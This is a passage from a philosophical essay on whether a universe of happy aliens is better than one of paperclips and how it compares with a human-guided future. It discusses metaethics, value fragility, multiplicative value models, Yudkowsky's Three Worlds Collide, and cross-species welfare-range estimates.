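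This account is less successful when the aliens use their own word for "right". Yudkowsky imagined the Pebblesorters, who care only about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size, which turn out to be prime numbers. They would find a galaxy of laughing humans pointless, and their word for "right" would refer to their own standard just as firmly as ours refers to H. They could run the pill test too, and would refuse any drug that made them prefer laughter to pebbles. Each side can therefore truthfully call its own standard right, in its own language. A relativist would say this is still relativism, with an unusual definition of "right". The account does explain why our values don't change when our wishes do, but it doesn't show a neutral party which standard to use.

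Unlike the Pebblesorters, octopuses who loved their young, enjoyed jokes and cared about strangers would rank both their own universe and the human-guided one above the paperclips. Humans and octopuses might never agree on which of their two universes is better, but they could agree that the paperclip universe is worst.

### Street's dilemma for realists

A realist hopes for more than this, namely a fact about value that would make the Pebblesorters wrong. In 2006 Street argued that evolution makes such facts very hard to know. Natural selection has strongly influenced what humans value. We care about our children partly because ancestors who didn't care left fewer descendants. If we had evolved more like lions, males might feel that they ought to kill another male's cubs. Street asks realists how this influence is related to the independent truths they believe in, and thinks that both possible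 answers are bad:

- If there is no relation, selection pushed our values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth, and it would be an astonishing coincidence if they had ended up close to it.
- If selection favoured ancestors who could detect moral truths, realists are making a scientific claim, and there is a simpler rival. Caring about children leads people to feed them, which explains why the attitude spread whether or not it was true.

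David Enoch replied in 2010 that the coincidence needn't be astonishing. Selection pushes creatures towards valuing whatever helps them survive. If survival is generally good, selection also pushes them towards valuing something that really is good. Our values could therefore end up near the truth even if selection didn't favour them for being true.

Street objects that replies of this kind assume the very sort of value judgement in question. A paperclip maximiser could argue in the same way that paperclips are good and its training pushed it towards valuing them, so by good fortune its values are correct. Realists can correctly answer that any defence of eyesight also relies on some observations. But people who can see mostly agree about where objects are, whereas humans and maximisers share none of the relevant value judgements.

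In 2012, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer argued instead that evolution easily explains why people favour their relatives and their own group, but not the principle that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own. Street's argument would then discredit our partiality but not impartial concern, which would extend to the aliens. Soares, however, suggests how evolution could have produced broad sympathy by accident. Our ancestors depended on people outside their families, couldn't calculate the reproductive benefit of each kindness, and developed too quickly for selection to narrow their sympathies again. If so, impartial concern has an evolutionary history too.

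The aliens' universe can be better than the paperclips whether realism or Street is right. If realism is true and happiness is among the real goods, their universe is better, other things being equal. If Street is right, it is better relative to anyone who cares about other creatures' happiness, which includes most of the people asking the question. But whether the maximiser has made a mistake does depend on which view is right.

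### Humans who look like paperclippers

The human-values view also assumes that "what humans value" picks out one standard. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions this in *An even deeper atheism*. Yudkowsky thinks small errors in a powerful agent's values can ruin nearly everything, and gives the example of a future that repeats one perfect experience forever because the agent's values leave out boredom. Carlsmith observes that some of his friends would be quite happy with such a future. If they still approved of it after long reflection, they would be paperclippers by Yudkowsky's standard.

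Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, support many of the same charities. But with unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might empty it of life. Classical utilitarians could also disagree among themselves because they have slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure. Carlsmith follows this reasoning to the point where a person can't trust even her own future self, because reading a book or falling in love might change her values slightly but permanently.

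Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks many humans would create a universe far better than one of paperclips. But he argues that anyone who rejects an AI or an alien for having slightly different values needs to explain why they don't reject other humans for the same reason. Human values might converge on reflection, but that prediction is unproven and convenient.

The strict test does not separate humans from aliens if we apply it consistently. A universe run by another human's ideals could be nearly worthless by mine, and a universe of affectionate octopuses might suit me better. Under a looser test, a future can be good without being exactly what I would have chosen, so other humans' futures pass, and the octopuses' probably does too. To favour humans as such, we would have to apply the strict test to aliens and the looser one to humans, which would need a separate argument,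 perhaps from loyalty.

### Agents with other plans

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith complains that these debates treat ethics as a contest over what to make out of spare matter. A powerful enough utilitarian might find that human bodies produce pleasure inefficiently, and so have much the same reason as a paperclip maximiser to use their atoms for something else. Carlsmith thinks decent people not only want different things from the maximiser but also give some weight to what other agents want, simply because those agents want it.

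Carlsmith imagines a sect of humans who love paperclips. They are kind, obey the law, and spend their own money filling their own garages with boxes of them. Most of us would think this a waste, but we wouldn't confiscate the boxes, just as we wouldn't confiscate a neighbour's stamp collection. He then supposes that someone wakes up in a peaceful alien civilisation that uses all its resources to make paperclips and has no suffering and little happiness. He thinks it very plausible that the visitor should mostly leave the aliens alone, even if the visitor could take over and replace the factories with something more fun.

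Carlsmith doesn't think every preference deserves to be satisfied. He rejects the theory that we should add up what everyone wants, partly because it would count the preferences of sadists, and he allows interference to prevent serious harm, such as child abuse.

The survivor's factory has a much weaker claim to be left alone than the sect does. If the factory has no mind, it has no wishes to respect. If it contains a maximiser that wants things, that maximiser is still about to destroy a ship it doesn't own. The ship's builders are dead and its passengers don't exist yet, which makes this different from breaking into an occupied house, but the maximiser is still doing more than using its own property.

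### Would reflective minds agree?

Whose standard we use would matter less if everyone who thought long enough ended up with the same one. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt they would. People already agree about many goods, such as health, but health is useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not survive once everyone has plenty of it. They compare moral reflection to a walk. People who walk ten metres from the same spot in any direction are still close together, but after a hundred miles they could be far apart.

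Forethought's essay reaches a similar result whether or not moral realism is true. If there are moral truths, they may strike most people as very odd, and people who learned them might not care. If there aren't any, people start from different intuitions and follow different rules about which arguments to accept, and nothing makes their conclusions converge. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best, out of a vast number that no one has ever had. Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade. People with ordinary tastes might keep the Milky Way while utilitarians took the other galaxies, and both groups could get almost everything they wanted.

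Moorhouse and MacAskill are asking how people could agree on a future that is close to the best possible, which is very demanding. Agreeing that happy aliens are better than paperclips is much easier, because people who disagree about which future is best can still agree on that ranking. Some negative utilitarians would dissent, since the alien universe contains suffering and the paperclip universe may not, but in most of the other disagreements that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe, both sides would choose the aliens.

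Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes a more hopeful proposal in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. He argues that AIs could become wiser, more virtuous and quicker than any human, and that we should eventually let them make most high-stakes decisions. They would first have to pass tests of alignment, coherence and skill at philosophy, and be willing to revise their values. They would follow any moral truths they found, or, if they found none, act on a compromise between the theories that humans would reach on reflection. As an illustration, he imagines a parliament in which totalists hold 50% of the seats, person-affecting theorists 30% and critical-level theorists 20%.

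This parliament can vote on the ship of ten billion aliens. The totalists vote for the aliens. The critical-level members join them if their level is 30 and oppose them if it is 45. Person-affecting members who count only those who will exist whatever happens would abstain, so the aliens win 70 to 0 at the lower level and 50 to 20 at the higher one. If those members instead hold that bad lives make a universe worse but good lives don't make it better, they vote for the paperclips, and the aliens either win 70 to 30 or tie. A compromise between human theories therefore doesn't guarantee that the aliens win, even though none of the theories gives paperclips any value.

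Bentham's Bulldog also considers whether we would like the AIs' advice. Someone about to drink from a poisoned glass has a reason to stop, because she would stop if she knew more, and he thinks we likewise have reason to follow what our wiser selves would want. That seems right when the wiser self is recognisably continuing our own thinking. But somebody has to decide which AIs reflect well, and his suggestions, asking professional philosophers and designing benchmarks, rely on human judgements about good reasoning. A maximiser could score highly on a philosophy exam and still want paperclips, so the choice of AIs has to depend mostly on the test of alignment, which also relies on human standards.

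Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, thinks there is probably a *cosmic host*, meaning one or more very powerful beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They might be distant civilisations, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. Their values might converge as they matured, or they might agree on norms as countries do. Bostrom suggests several reasons to respect such norms. The norms might be part of what morality is. We might owe the host some deference, as a train passenger should leave the window open if everyone else in the compartment has asked for it. And if there are independent moral truths, it would be strange to assume that our species, with its peculiar evolutionary history, is better at finding them than beings who surpass us at almost everything else.

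This last reason should make humans less confident, but it assumes that the host is trying to find out what is good. Bostrom allows that the host might consist mostly of AIs whose makers failed to align them, and that such failures might all produce the same goal. If that goal were paperclips, the host would prefer the paperclip universe. If the host's norms are part of morality, we might have to accept that it was right, though Bostrom leaves room for using an idealised version of the norms instead. If we were deferring to the host only as experts, we would have no reason to continue, because being good at making paperclips is not evidence of knowing what is valuable. The case of the train passenger gives us a reason to be polite to the host, but we can be polite and still think the paperclip universe is worse.

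Some norms might appeal more widely because almost any civilisation would benefit from them. A 2026 discussion of *Schelling Goodness and Shared Morality as a Goal* considers what very different civilisations might expect one another to call good, and suggests openness to new information, since a closed society adapts badly when conditions change. But the discussion also notes that openness to experience doesn't show up consistently as a personality trait outside Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, so even a norm that looks universal may reflect the culture of whoever proposed it. A paperclip maximiser could also be as open to new information as anyone, because openness would help it make more paperclips.

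## Whether happiness is enough to make an alien future good

Humans and octopuses could agree that the paperclip universe is worst and still disagree about r, the value of the alien universe as a fraction of the value of the human-guided one. People who think r is close to zero usually accept that the aliens are happy. But they think a good future also needs other things, and that a future missing just one of them could have almost no value.

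### One missing ingredient

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that human values have many parts, and that some of these parts are so important that a future without one of them would be almost worthless. He imagines three minds that each share nearly all our values:

- A mind that doesn't get bored finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time.
- A mind that wants pleasant feelings but doesn't care what they are about feels as if it has made a great discovery and helped a friend, though it has done neither.
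- A mind that doesn't value experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them.

Yudkowsky doesn't think every omission would be so serious. When he tried to list the few qualities that matter most, he chose sympathy, boredom and consciousness. He thought losing any one of them would destroy most of the future's expected value, but that we might want to befriend an alien species that had evolved all three. The octopuses who love their young and spend centuries on hard problems for fun would probably have all three.

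Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent species need not get bored. A creature that never tries anything new will miss better options, but it can explore without feeling boredom. A paperclip maximiser would look for better ways to make paperclips only while it expected the search to yield more paperclips overall, and would then use the best method it had found forever. Humans go on wanting new things even when there is nothing more to gain. Evolution made our ancestors curious because curiosity was useful, and we came to enjoy novelty for its own sake. Aliens without this taste might settle on the most exciting level of the most exciting video game and play it for a billion years, while unconscious machines looked for a better one.

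The economist Robin Hanson doubted that even humans care so much about novelty. He argued that many people are happy to keep succeeding in the same way year after year, and buy a new car mainly for the status. Yudkowsky answered that these people don't eat the same dinner every night or watch the same film on every trip to the cinema. That shows they like some variety, but not that a life with much less of it would be nearly worthless.

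### Tiled bliss

A universe filled with one repeated experience is the best test of whether happiness is enough. Suppose a civilisation turns all its matter into tiny devices, and each device runs the same second of perfect bliss over and over. A hedonist sees nothing wrong with this, provided each repetition counts separately, because to a hedonist boredom is bad only because it feels bad, and nobody in this universe feels it.

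The hedonist is right that the tedium exists only for someone watching from outside. If a woman lost her memory every night and woke each morning to the same delicious breakfast, her thousandth would be as good for her as the first, even if it were dull to watch. But most of us would still think she was missing something, because she couldn't finish a book or get to know anyone. The blissful devices can't do these things either, since a second is too short. So the better objection to tiled bliss is that it leaves out most of what people do with their lives, which would be just as true if every second were different.

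In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a mistake about what makes a life good could be disastrous in either direction. If friendship and knowledge are essential to a good life, a future full of "happiness machines" might lose almost everything of value. But if only conscious experience matters, a future of rich and varied lives might waste an enormous amount of matter that could have supported far more happiness.

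Suppose a certain amount of matter could support either of these:

| Use of the matter | Pleasure | Friendship, knowledge and other goods |
|---|---|---|
| Human-guided civilisation | 10 | 90 |
| Tiled bliss | 1,000 | 0 |

A hedonist compares 1,000 with 10 and gets r = 100. Someone who values all these goods and adds them up compares 1,000 with 100 and gets r = 10, which still makes tiled bliss much better. So someone can believe that happiness isn't the only good and still think tiled bliss is a good future. To think it a bad one, they must also believe either that pleasure can add only a limited amount of value or that pleasure is worth little without the other goods. Yudkowsky's argument depends on one of these beliefs, and the examples of the three minds are meant to make them plausible.

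One commenter in an online discussion of non-human successors supported the second belief by comparing pleasure to a finger with which nature points us towards learning, play and good relationships. Filling the universe with bliss, on this view, would be like filling it with pointing fingers. Pleasure may have evolved to do this, but a thing's value can be unrelated to the job it evolved to do. Parental love evolved because it helped genes to spread, and few parents think that is why it is valuable.

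### The Superhappies and the Babyeaters

Yudkowsky wrote the novella *Three Worlds Collide* partly to illustrate his views on the nature of morality. In it, humans meet two alien species with very different values. The opening chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens*, is set in a future where AI never worked but humans can travel faster than light.

The Babyeaters are crystalline, insect-like creatures who eat most of their own children. The children are conscious and take days to die in their parents' stomachs. The Babyeaters don't regret this. They kept doing it after they had the means to stop, and their word for "good" translates as "to eat children". In other ways they are rather decent. They meet the human ship first and don't fire on it, and they share their scientific knowledge freely.

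The Superhappies want everyone to have as much pleasure as possible and nobody to suffer. They feel other people's pain as their own, and their technology is far ahead of ours. They are appalled by the Babyeaters, and also by humans, who let their children experience pain and embarrassment. They propose that all three species change:

- The Babyeaters will eat their children only before the children become conscious.
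- Humans will give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles.
- The Superhappies will learn to enjoy more complex pleasures, make art that humans like and acquire a sense of humour.
- To compensate the Babyeaters, humans and Superhappies will also have extra infants and eat most of them before they become conscious.

In the "Normal Ending", humanity accepts the bargain, and humans lose a part of their nature that many of them want to keep. The crew know they could escape it by blowing up the star where the three species met, but that would also stop the Superhappies from rescuing the Babyeaters' children, and the captain won't sacrifice those children to keep humanity as it is. In the "True Ending", the crew instead blow up the star of a human colony, and one of them dies shouting "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!" The explosion closes the only known route from the Superhappies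 to the rest of humanity but leaves their route to the Babyeaters open. The colony has fifteen billion people, and there isn't time to evacuate even a tenth of its children.

According to All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, a page on a storytelling wiki, readers very often say they thought the Normal Ending was better. Yudkowsky told readers he had made the Superhappies as nice as an alien species could be while remaining opposed to human values. Even the captain who is ready to accept their offer thinks it will make people less than human, though he adds that they will still have art, stories and love.

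But the choice between the endings is a poor guide to how good a Superhappy universe would be, because a person can resist the aliens and still think their lives are excellent, as with Williams's visitors. If the ship heading for the empty planets carried Superhappies, the survivor would only have to ask how good their lives would be. The Superhappies are much closer to us than the blissful devices are. They have sympathy and consciousness, two of the three qualities on Yudkowsky's list, though they seem to need less variety than we do.

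The Babyeaters' universe could easily be worse than the paperclip universe. Suppose that for every adult with a welfare of +50, ten children die horribly with a welfare of −20 each. The total is 50 − 200 = −150, and more scientific and artistic achievements wouldn't improve it much. So a complex civilisation of conscious beings with a strong sense of right and wrong can still be worse than nothing.

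One reader thought the story contradicted Yudkowsky's claim that a future which doesn't inherit human morals will contain almost nothing of worth, since the story's humans care a great deal about the Babyeaters' children. Yudkowsky replied that the story uses its species to explore differences of opinion among humans and isn't about real aliens. A more direct answer is that wanting to rescue a child from agony implies that the child's suffering is bad, but not that her civilisation adds much good to the universe. An alien universe could therefore be worth little even if it would be terrible to hurt the beings who fill it.

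### A culture that nobody experiences

The Superhappies have plenty of happiness but perhaps too little else of value. Members of another alien civilisation could write histories, argue about mathematics and build strange cities without being conscious at all.

Soares takes this possibility seriously. He sorts alien species by whether they are conscious and by what they do with their galaxies:

| | Conscious | Not conscious |
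|---|---|---|
| Pointless goals | Feeling beings turn galaxies into something almost worthless | Beings that feel nothing do the same |
| Wonderful goals | Feeling beings turn galaxies into something strange and marvellous | Beings that feel nothing do the same |

Soares calls the alien species with wonderful goals "brethren", even when they aren't conscious. He thinks it plausible that humans, on reflection, would strongly prefer a universe of evolved creatures living their own kind of life to an empty one, even if none of them felt anything. He points out that such aliens could have an amazing history and a very odd culture, and be fascinating to talk to. He treats our excitement at the idea of meeting them as a fallible clue to what we would value after more thought.

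A hedonist would rank the four boxes differently. If a trillion conscious aliens were delighted by making paperclips, their universe would be full of happiness, however pointless the paperclips were. The culture that nobody experiences would be worth the same as the paperclip universe.

Some of Soares's reasons also stop applying once humans are gone. He suggests that much of the value of alien civilisations might come from their contact with ours, and from the fairness of giving them their share of the stars. After the plague, nobody is left to enjoy talking with them or to treat them fairly. Soares still thinks a galaxy belonging to such a species would probably be better than an empty one, even on its own, but he would be much more confident if he knew that its inhabitants could experience it.

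In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler is more doubtful. He asks how many of us would want to live much longer if we had to spend the extra years like sleepwalkers, unaware of anything we did. We might gain encyclopaedic knowledge, become extraordinary pianists, or even finish a great novel that no one, including us, would ever consciously read. Erler thinks few people would accept. He then imagines a world of unconscious systems like AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and other board games at a superhuman level. Some make progress in science, others in morals or culture, and no conscious being ever notices. He doubts that such a world would have much value.

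The sleepwalker example has a weakness, because it is about what we would choose for ourselves. A novelist could refuse to live as a sleepwalker and still hope that her book gets finished. The AlphaZero example avoids this problem, since nobody in it has anything to gain or lose. It also removes the main source of our excitement about Soares's brethren. When we picture their cities, we tend to picture ourselves walking in them, as we do with Moore's two worlds. If we manage to imagine the cities without visitors, they seem about as valuable as the museums buried inside a dead planet.

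Neither writer claims to have settled the matter. Soares isn't sure that feelings separate beings who matter morally from those who don't, and on some theories of welfare a being can fare well without them. Erler accepts that knowledge and achievement might be possible without experience, but questions how much they would then be worth. Both writers agree that conscious successors would be a safer choice.

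### Scott Alexander's conditions

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), tells two stories about AIs inheriting the galaxy. In the good one, the AIs are recognisably people. They remember humans fondly, quarrel about politics, put up monuments to great robots, and make art that might be as hard for us to understand as *Ulysses* would be for a caveman. In the bad one, an unconscious paperclip maximiser spreads as a cloud of tiny machines and erases every record of us. Alexander expects something in between, and whether he would accept it depends on which parts of each story came true.

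He hopes for four things in particular:

- The heirs are conscious. Alexander thinks the permanent loss of consciousness might be a total loss.
- They are distinct individuals and not one enormous mind.
- They have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Even a paperclip maximiser would study physics, but it might have no use for music.
- They don't take our place by force. Alexander would resist an alien fleet that came to kill us, however advanced and conscious the aliens were, because people have rights to life, liberty and property.

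The aliens in our comparison meet the last condition because a plague killed the humans. The conditions about art and individuality are more open to dispute. One of Alexander's readers objected that if the heirs are joyful, it shouldn't matter whether their joy comes from anything we would recognise as art, just as a person who loves detective stories matters no less than one who loves great literature.

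The reader's objection is strongest if art is only a sign of an inner life. Music and curiosity are some evidence that a new kind of mind has one, but if we already know that the aliens are conscious and happy, we no longer need the evidence. Art can then make their universe better only if it is valuable in itself or makes them happier. The same is true of individuality. A hedonist has no reason to prefer a billion happy individuals to one mind with the same total happiness, but someone who values love and friendship has a good reason to want more than one mind.

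Alexander's conditions also concern handing over the future while humans are still here. An alien universe could fail one of them, perhaps by having no music, and still be far better than a universe of paperclips.

### Easygoing and fussy views

Moorhouse and MacAskill give a more general account of why a future that seems wonderful might be worth so little. On their scale, 0 is extinction with no morally valuable successor, and 1 is the best future humanity could feasibly reach, meaning one better than 99.99% of the ways things might go. They call a future "mostly great" if it scores above 0.5.

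These numbers come from comparing gambles. Suppose the survivor has enough power for only one job after shutting down the factory, and can either guide the alien ship to a safe landing or start up a vault of frozen human embryos. The vault has a 1 in 20 chance of leading to the human-guided universe, and if it fails, the galaxy stays lifeless. If the human-guided universe is worth 1 and a lifeless galaxy is worth 0, the vault has an expected value of 0.05. Someone who thinks the alien universe is worth 0.5 should hope the survivor lands the ship, while someone who thinks it is worth 0.01 should hope the survivor starts the vault.

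An *easygoing* view gives a high score to many different futures, and a *fussy* view to very few. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider how likely we are to reach a mostly great future if we survive but nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcomes. They count a view as fussy if it puts that chance very low, for example at less than 1%.

They illustrate the easygoing kind with a future in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy, free to live as they like, at peace with one another and kind to animals. Someone who cares mainly that people can live the lives they want would call this mostly great. But a totalist might call it a tiny fraction of what was possible, because people who stay near one star leave the rest of the galaxy empty. On such a view, a mostly great future has to use nearly all the available matter in very specific ways.

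The alien and human-guided universes contain the same amount of matter, so neither is better because of its size. A fussy totalist could still think the aliens use their matter badly. If the best possible experience produces a thousand times as much welfare per star as the octopuses' lives do, the octopuses' universe scores 0.001, however much they enjoy their lives. Humans who lived the same way would get the same score.

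### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that the goods in a future might multiply. If there are N factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and each gets a score between 0 and 1, the value of the future is

V = x₁ × x₂ × … × x_N

A future that scores 0.5 on each of five factors has only about 3% of the possible value, since V = 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03. A single low score can reduce the value as much. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but multiply to only about 0.02. This is a mathematical version of Yudkowsky's claim that a future can lose almost all its value by lacking one ingredient.

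In the essay's main example, each of the five scores is a random number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The average future is again worth about 0.03, and half of all futures are worth less than 0.01. Even a future better than 99.9% of the others reaches only about 0.48. The average future is worth about 6.5% as much as that very lucky one, which is a fairer standard than a perfect score on everything.

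These results depend heavily on the decision to multiply. Suppose we give the Superhappies 1 for happiness, 1 for sympathy, 0.9 for knowledge, 0.3 for variety and 0 for humour. Their average is 0.64, so if the goods add up, their universe is mostly great. But if the goods multiply, it is worth nothing, the same as a universe of paperclips. It is very hard to believe that lacking humour could make a universe worthless, and much easier to believe that lacking consciousness could, whatever the other scores.

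Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplication with the example of someone whose life is going well in every way except that she has chronic pain or severe depression. One such problem can bring her well-being close to that of an ordinary life. But an ordinary life is still far above zero, so the example shows that one flaw can greatly reduce value without showing that it can remove nearly all of it. A more plausible formula would multiply by a few factors, perhaps including consciousness, and add up the rest. The size of r would then depend on which goods are multiplied and which are added, and a reasonable person could put variety in either group.

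The formula also can't account for the Babyeaters, because if no factor can fall below 0, no future can be worse than a lifeless one. Allowing negative scores would be worse, since two terrible features would multiply to give a good result. Suffering therefore has to be counted separately.

Finally, the human-guided universe has to go through the same calculation. If it scores 0.8 on each of five factors and the aliens score 0.5, then

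r = 0.5⁵ / 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.031 / 0.328 ≈ 0.095

and the aliens get less than a tenth of the value. If humans also score 0.5, r is 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill developed the model mainly to show how much value human futures could lose. It makes the alien universe look much worse than the human-guided one only if we have some reason to expect humans to do better on these factors.

### Between the paperclips and the human-guided universe

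The table compares the value of different alien futures under four positions, assuming that none of these futures contains much suffering and that paperclips are worth zero.

| Position | Octopuses with friends, jokes and music | Superhappies | Tiled bliss | Culture without experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Level with the human-guided universe if they are equally happy | Probably above the human-guided universe | Perhaps far above the human-guided universe | Level with paperclips |
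| Many goods that add up | Close to the human-guided universe | Fairly high | High, unless there is a limit to what pleasure can add | Above paperclips if some goods need no experience |
| Many goods that multiply | High only if they do well on every factor | Near paperclips if one important factor is very low | Near paperclips | Level with paperclips if experience is a factor |
| Easygoing concern for people living as they wish | Close to the human-guided universe | Close to the human-guided universe | Low, since nobody in it lives a life of their own | Level with paperclips, if only conscious beings count as people |

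Yudkowsky's argument is closest to the third row, though he would rank the octopuses fairly high because they have the qualities he cares about most. Soares would rank a culture without experience somewhere above paperclips, while Erler would rank it little or no higher than paperclips. Soares also guesses that a typical alien species would do far worse than humans guided by reflection, even excluding species with pointless or cruel goals.

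The table makes the human-guided universe look easier to rank than it is. On the human-values view, it is at or near the top because it contains what humans would want after long reflection. But if humans thought for a thousand years and chose friendship, music and occasional unhappiness over the greatest possible pleasure, a hedonist would have to say that they had chosen wrongly and that the Superhappies would have made better use of the universe.

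## How to compare and add happiness across different kinds of mind

A hedonist who says that the Superhappies would make better use of the universe than humans assumes that Superhappy and human pleasure can be measured on one scale, but nobody has such a scale. People can roughly compare their happiness with one another's because they have similar brains and can talk about how they feel, but neither fact helps much with an octopus-like alien.

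### What the sum needs

Adding up the happiness in a universe requires a zero point, a common unit and a counting rule. The zero point is the level at which a life is neither good nor bad for the one living it. The unit lets us compare one being's happiness with another's, and the counting rule determines how many beings there are.

The ship of ten billion aliens shows which comparisons need which of these. Suppose we score each alien on a scale suited to its own species, with zero in the right place. Nine billion lives at +50 and one billion at −50 add up to +400 billion alien units. If one alien unit is worth *m* human units, the total in human units is

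V = m × 400 billion

The factor *m* is the aliens' *moral weight*. The alien universe is better than the paperclips for any *m* above zero, so we can judge it better than nothing without a common unit of happiness. We do need a common unit to judge whether it is half as good as a human future. If the human-guided universe holds 400 billion human units, then *r* equals *m*, and the alien universe is half as good only if *m* is 0.5.

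This works because all the aliens belong to one species. Suppose instead that the nine billion happy lives belong to octopuses, and the billion wretched ones to shrimp-like animals that the octopuses farm. Each species now has its own weight:

V = 9 billion × 50 × m(octopus) − 1 billion × 50 × m(shrimp)

The total is positive only if a shrimp unit is worth less than nine octopus units. So if the happy beings and the miserable ones have different kinds of mind, even comparing their universe with one of paperclips can require a common unit.

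### Finding zero

Suppose we have misjudged how the aliens feel, and every life on the ship is 45 points worse than we thought. The happy ones are then at +5, the wretched ones are at −95, and the total is −50 billion. Applying a critical level of 45 to our original estimates gives the same total, but a critical level is a moral claim about which lives make a universe better, while our misjudgment is a factual mistake.

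Asking aliens whether they are glad to be alive may not tell us whether their lives are good overall, because evolution tends to give creatures a strong wish to survive whether or not they enjoy themselves. It might be better to ask whether they would skip a typical hour if doing so had no other effects, as many people would skip an hour at the dentist. But this test could miss ways a life can go badly without hurting. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists this as an open problem. Researchers know little about sources of ill-being other than felt unpleasantness, which might prevent them from telling whose lives are bad overall.

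Evolution may also have made the worst pains of humans and other animals stronger than their best pleasures. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no meal or mating affects those chances as much per second. Aliens who evolved under similar pressures might have the same imbalance. It might be reversed on a planet where a creature could gain a lifetime's worth of offspring in one lucky minute, and a designed mind needn't have an imbalance at all.

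Whether a civilisation is better than no life at all can also depend on the theory of what makes life good. In *Optimism, Repetition, and Hopes for the Size of the Cosmos*, Schwitzgebel (2023) asks what we should hope for on a planet on the far side of the galaxy that we'll never interact with. He thinks most people would choose families, poetry and politics over sterile rock, even with the cruelty and disappointment that come with them. He sees no good hedonic case for this hope, because suffering is widespread and might easily outweigh pleasure, so he appeals to the value of flourishing lives. A hedonist who studied the same planet might conclude that it would be better without life.

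### Should every mind get the same range?

The simplest way to get a common unit is to assume that all minds have the same *welfare range*, the distance between the best and worst a being can feel at a given time. An octopus at the top of its range would then be as well off as a human at the top of hers.

This looks fair, but it is hard to decide who gets a range. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a similar proposal for preferences, which gives every agent an equal say by putting their preferences on scales of equal size. They object that a digital thermostat might then get as much weight as a psychologically complex mind. If we limit the rule to conscious minds, a barely conscious worm still gets as much weight as a human. On a planet we know nothing about, we also wouldn't know which things should get equal weight.

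The size of the range doesn't fix the zero point either. If humans can go from −50 to +50, an alien with an equal range might go from −90 to +10, and its best day would be only a fifth as good as ours.

### Counting neurons

Another proposal is to weight minds by brain size, usually measured in neurons. In Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, Brian Tomasik finds this plausible because a bigger brain does more of the processing that matters morally. But he also finds it plausible to care about the organism as a unit, since it takes only one action at a time however many neurons contributed to the decision.

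Much of a brain may also have little to do with welfare. Shulman and Bostrom note that a lot of human cortex handles detailed vision, yet blind people seem just as aware as anyone else. If an alien species had eyes all over its body and a huge visual cortex, a neuron count could greatly overstate how much its members can enjoy or suffer.

Counting neurons fails completely for aliens that have none. A crystalline creature or a mind in a computer would get no weight, however happy it was. We could count signals or calculations instead, but then we'd need to know how many of a computer's operations equal one firing of a neuron, so we'd still need to find a common unit.

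### The Rethink Priorities estimates

The most systematic attempt to compare welfare across species covers eleven farmed animals. Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* assumes hedonism and the impartial view. Since no accepted instrument measures how intense a pleasure is, the research organisation's staff looked for indirect evidence in four steps:

1. They made assumptions about what pleasure and pain are for, such as helping an animal learn or weigh its options.
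2. They listed over a hundred traits that might vary with those functions.
3. They searched the scientific literature for evidence of each trait in each species.
4. They combined the results in several models and ran simulations to get a spread of estimates.

They then adjusted the results for the chance that the animal feels nothing and for how fast it might experience time. Some results are below, with humans set at 1.

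| Animal | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopus | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Bee | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Silkworm | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

These figures compare how intense feelings can get at a single time, so they don't mean that three chickens are worth one person. A full comparison would also include how long each animal lives. An animal that has half our range and lives for ten years has a sixteenth of the capacity for welfare of a human who lives for eighty years.

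Rethink Priorities calls the estimates placeholders, and its researchers find it implausible that bees rank above salmon. They kept that result because they knew of no principled way to change it. The estimates also assume that only pleasure and pain matter. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of welfare and welfare range estimates* argues that another theory would probably change the estimated differences between humans and animals by less than a factor of ten, since pleasure and pain are a large part of welfare on most theories.

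The octopus figure is a poor fit for our octopus-like aliens. Using it would make r about 0.2, or anywhere from 0.004 to 1.5 across the whole spread. But the figure includes a discount for the chance that octopuses feel nothing, which can't apply to aliens who are happy by description. More importantly, unlike octopuses, the aliens share no ancestry with us. Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, defends the project but warns that similar behaviour is better evidence of similar faculties in creatures that share our anatomy and ancestry. He would not simply extend the method to non-biological systems.

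Evolved aliens are perhaps an intermediate case. If they move about, face danger and have to learn, they may well have evolved something that functions like pain. Those traits would then give us some evidence about what their feelings do, but not much about how strong those feelings are. If someone designed a mind to behave exactly as if it were in pain, its behaviour might be evidence only of the designer's skill.

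### Whose hour?

Minds may not all experience time at the same rate, which would complicate using it as a unit for comparing happiness, even though it seems not to depend on anatomy. A hummingbird reacts to some things much faster than a person can. Muehlhauser (2018), in *Preliminary thoughts on moral weight*, suggests that if it consciously controls some of those reactions, it should have more moments of consciousness per minute than we do. The difference could be far larger for digital minds, which Shulman and Bostrom think could probably run thousands of times faster than human minds, and perhaps millions.

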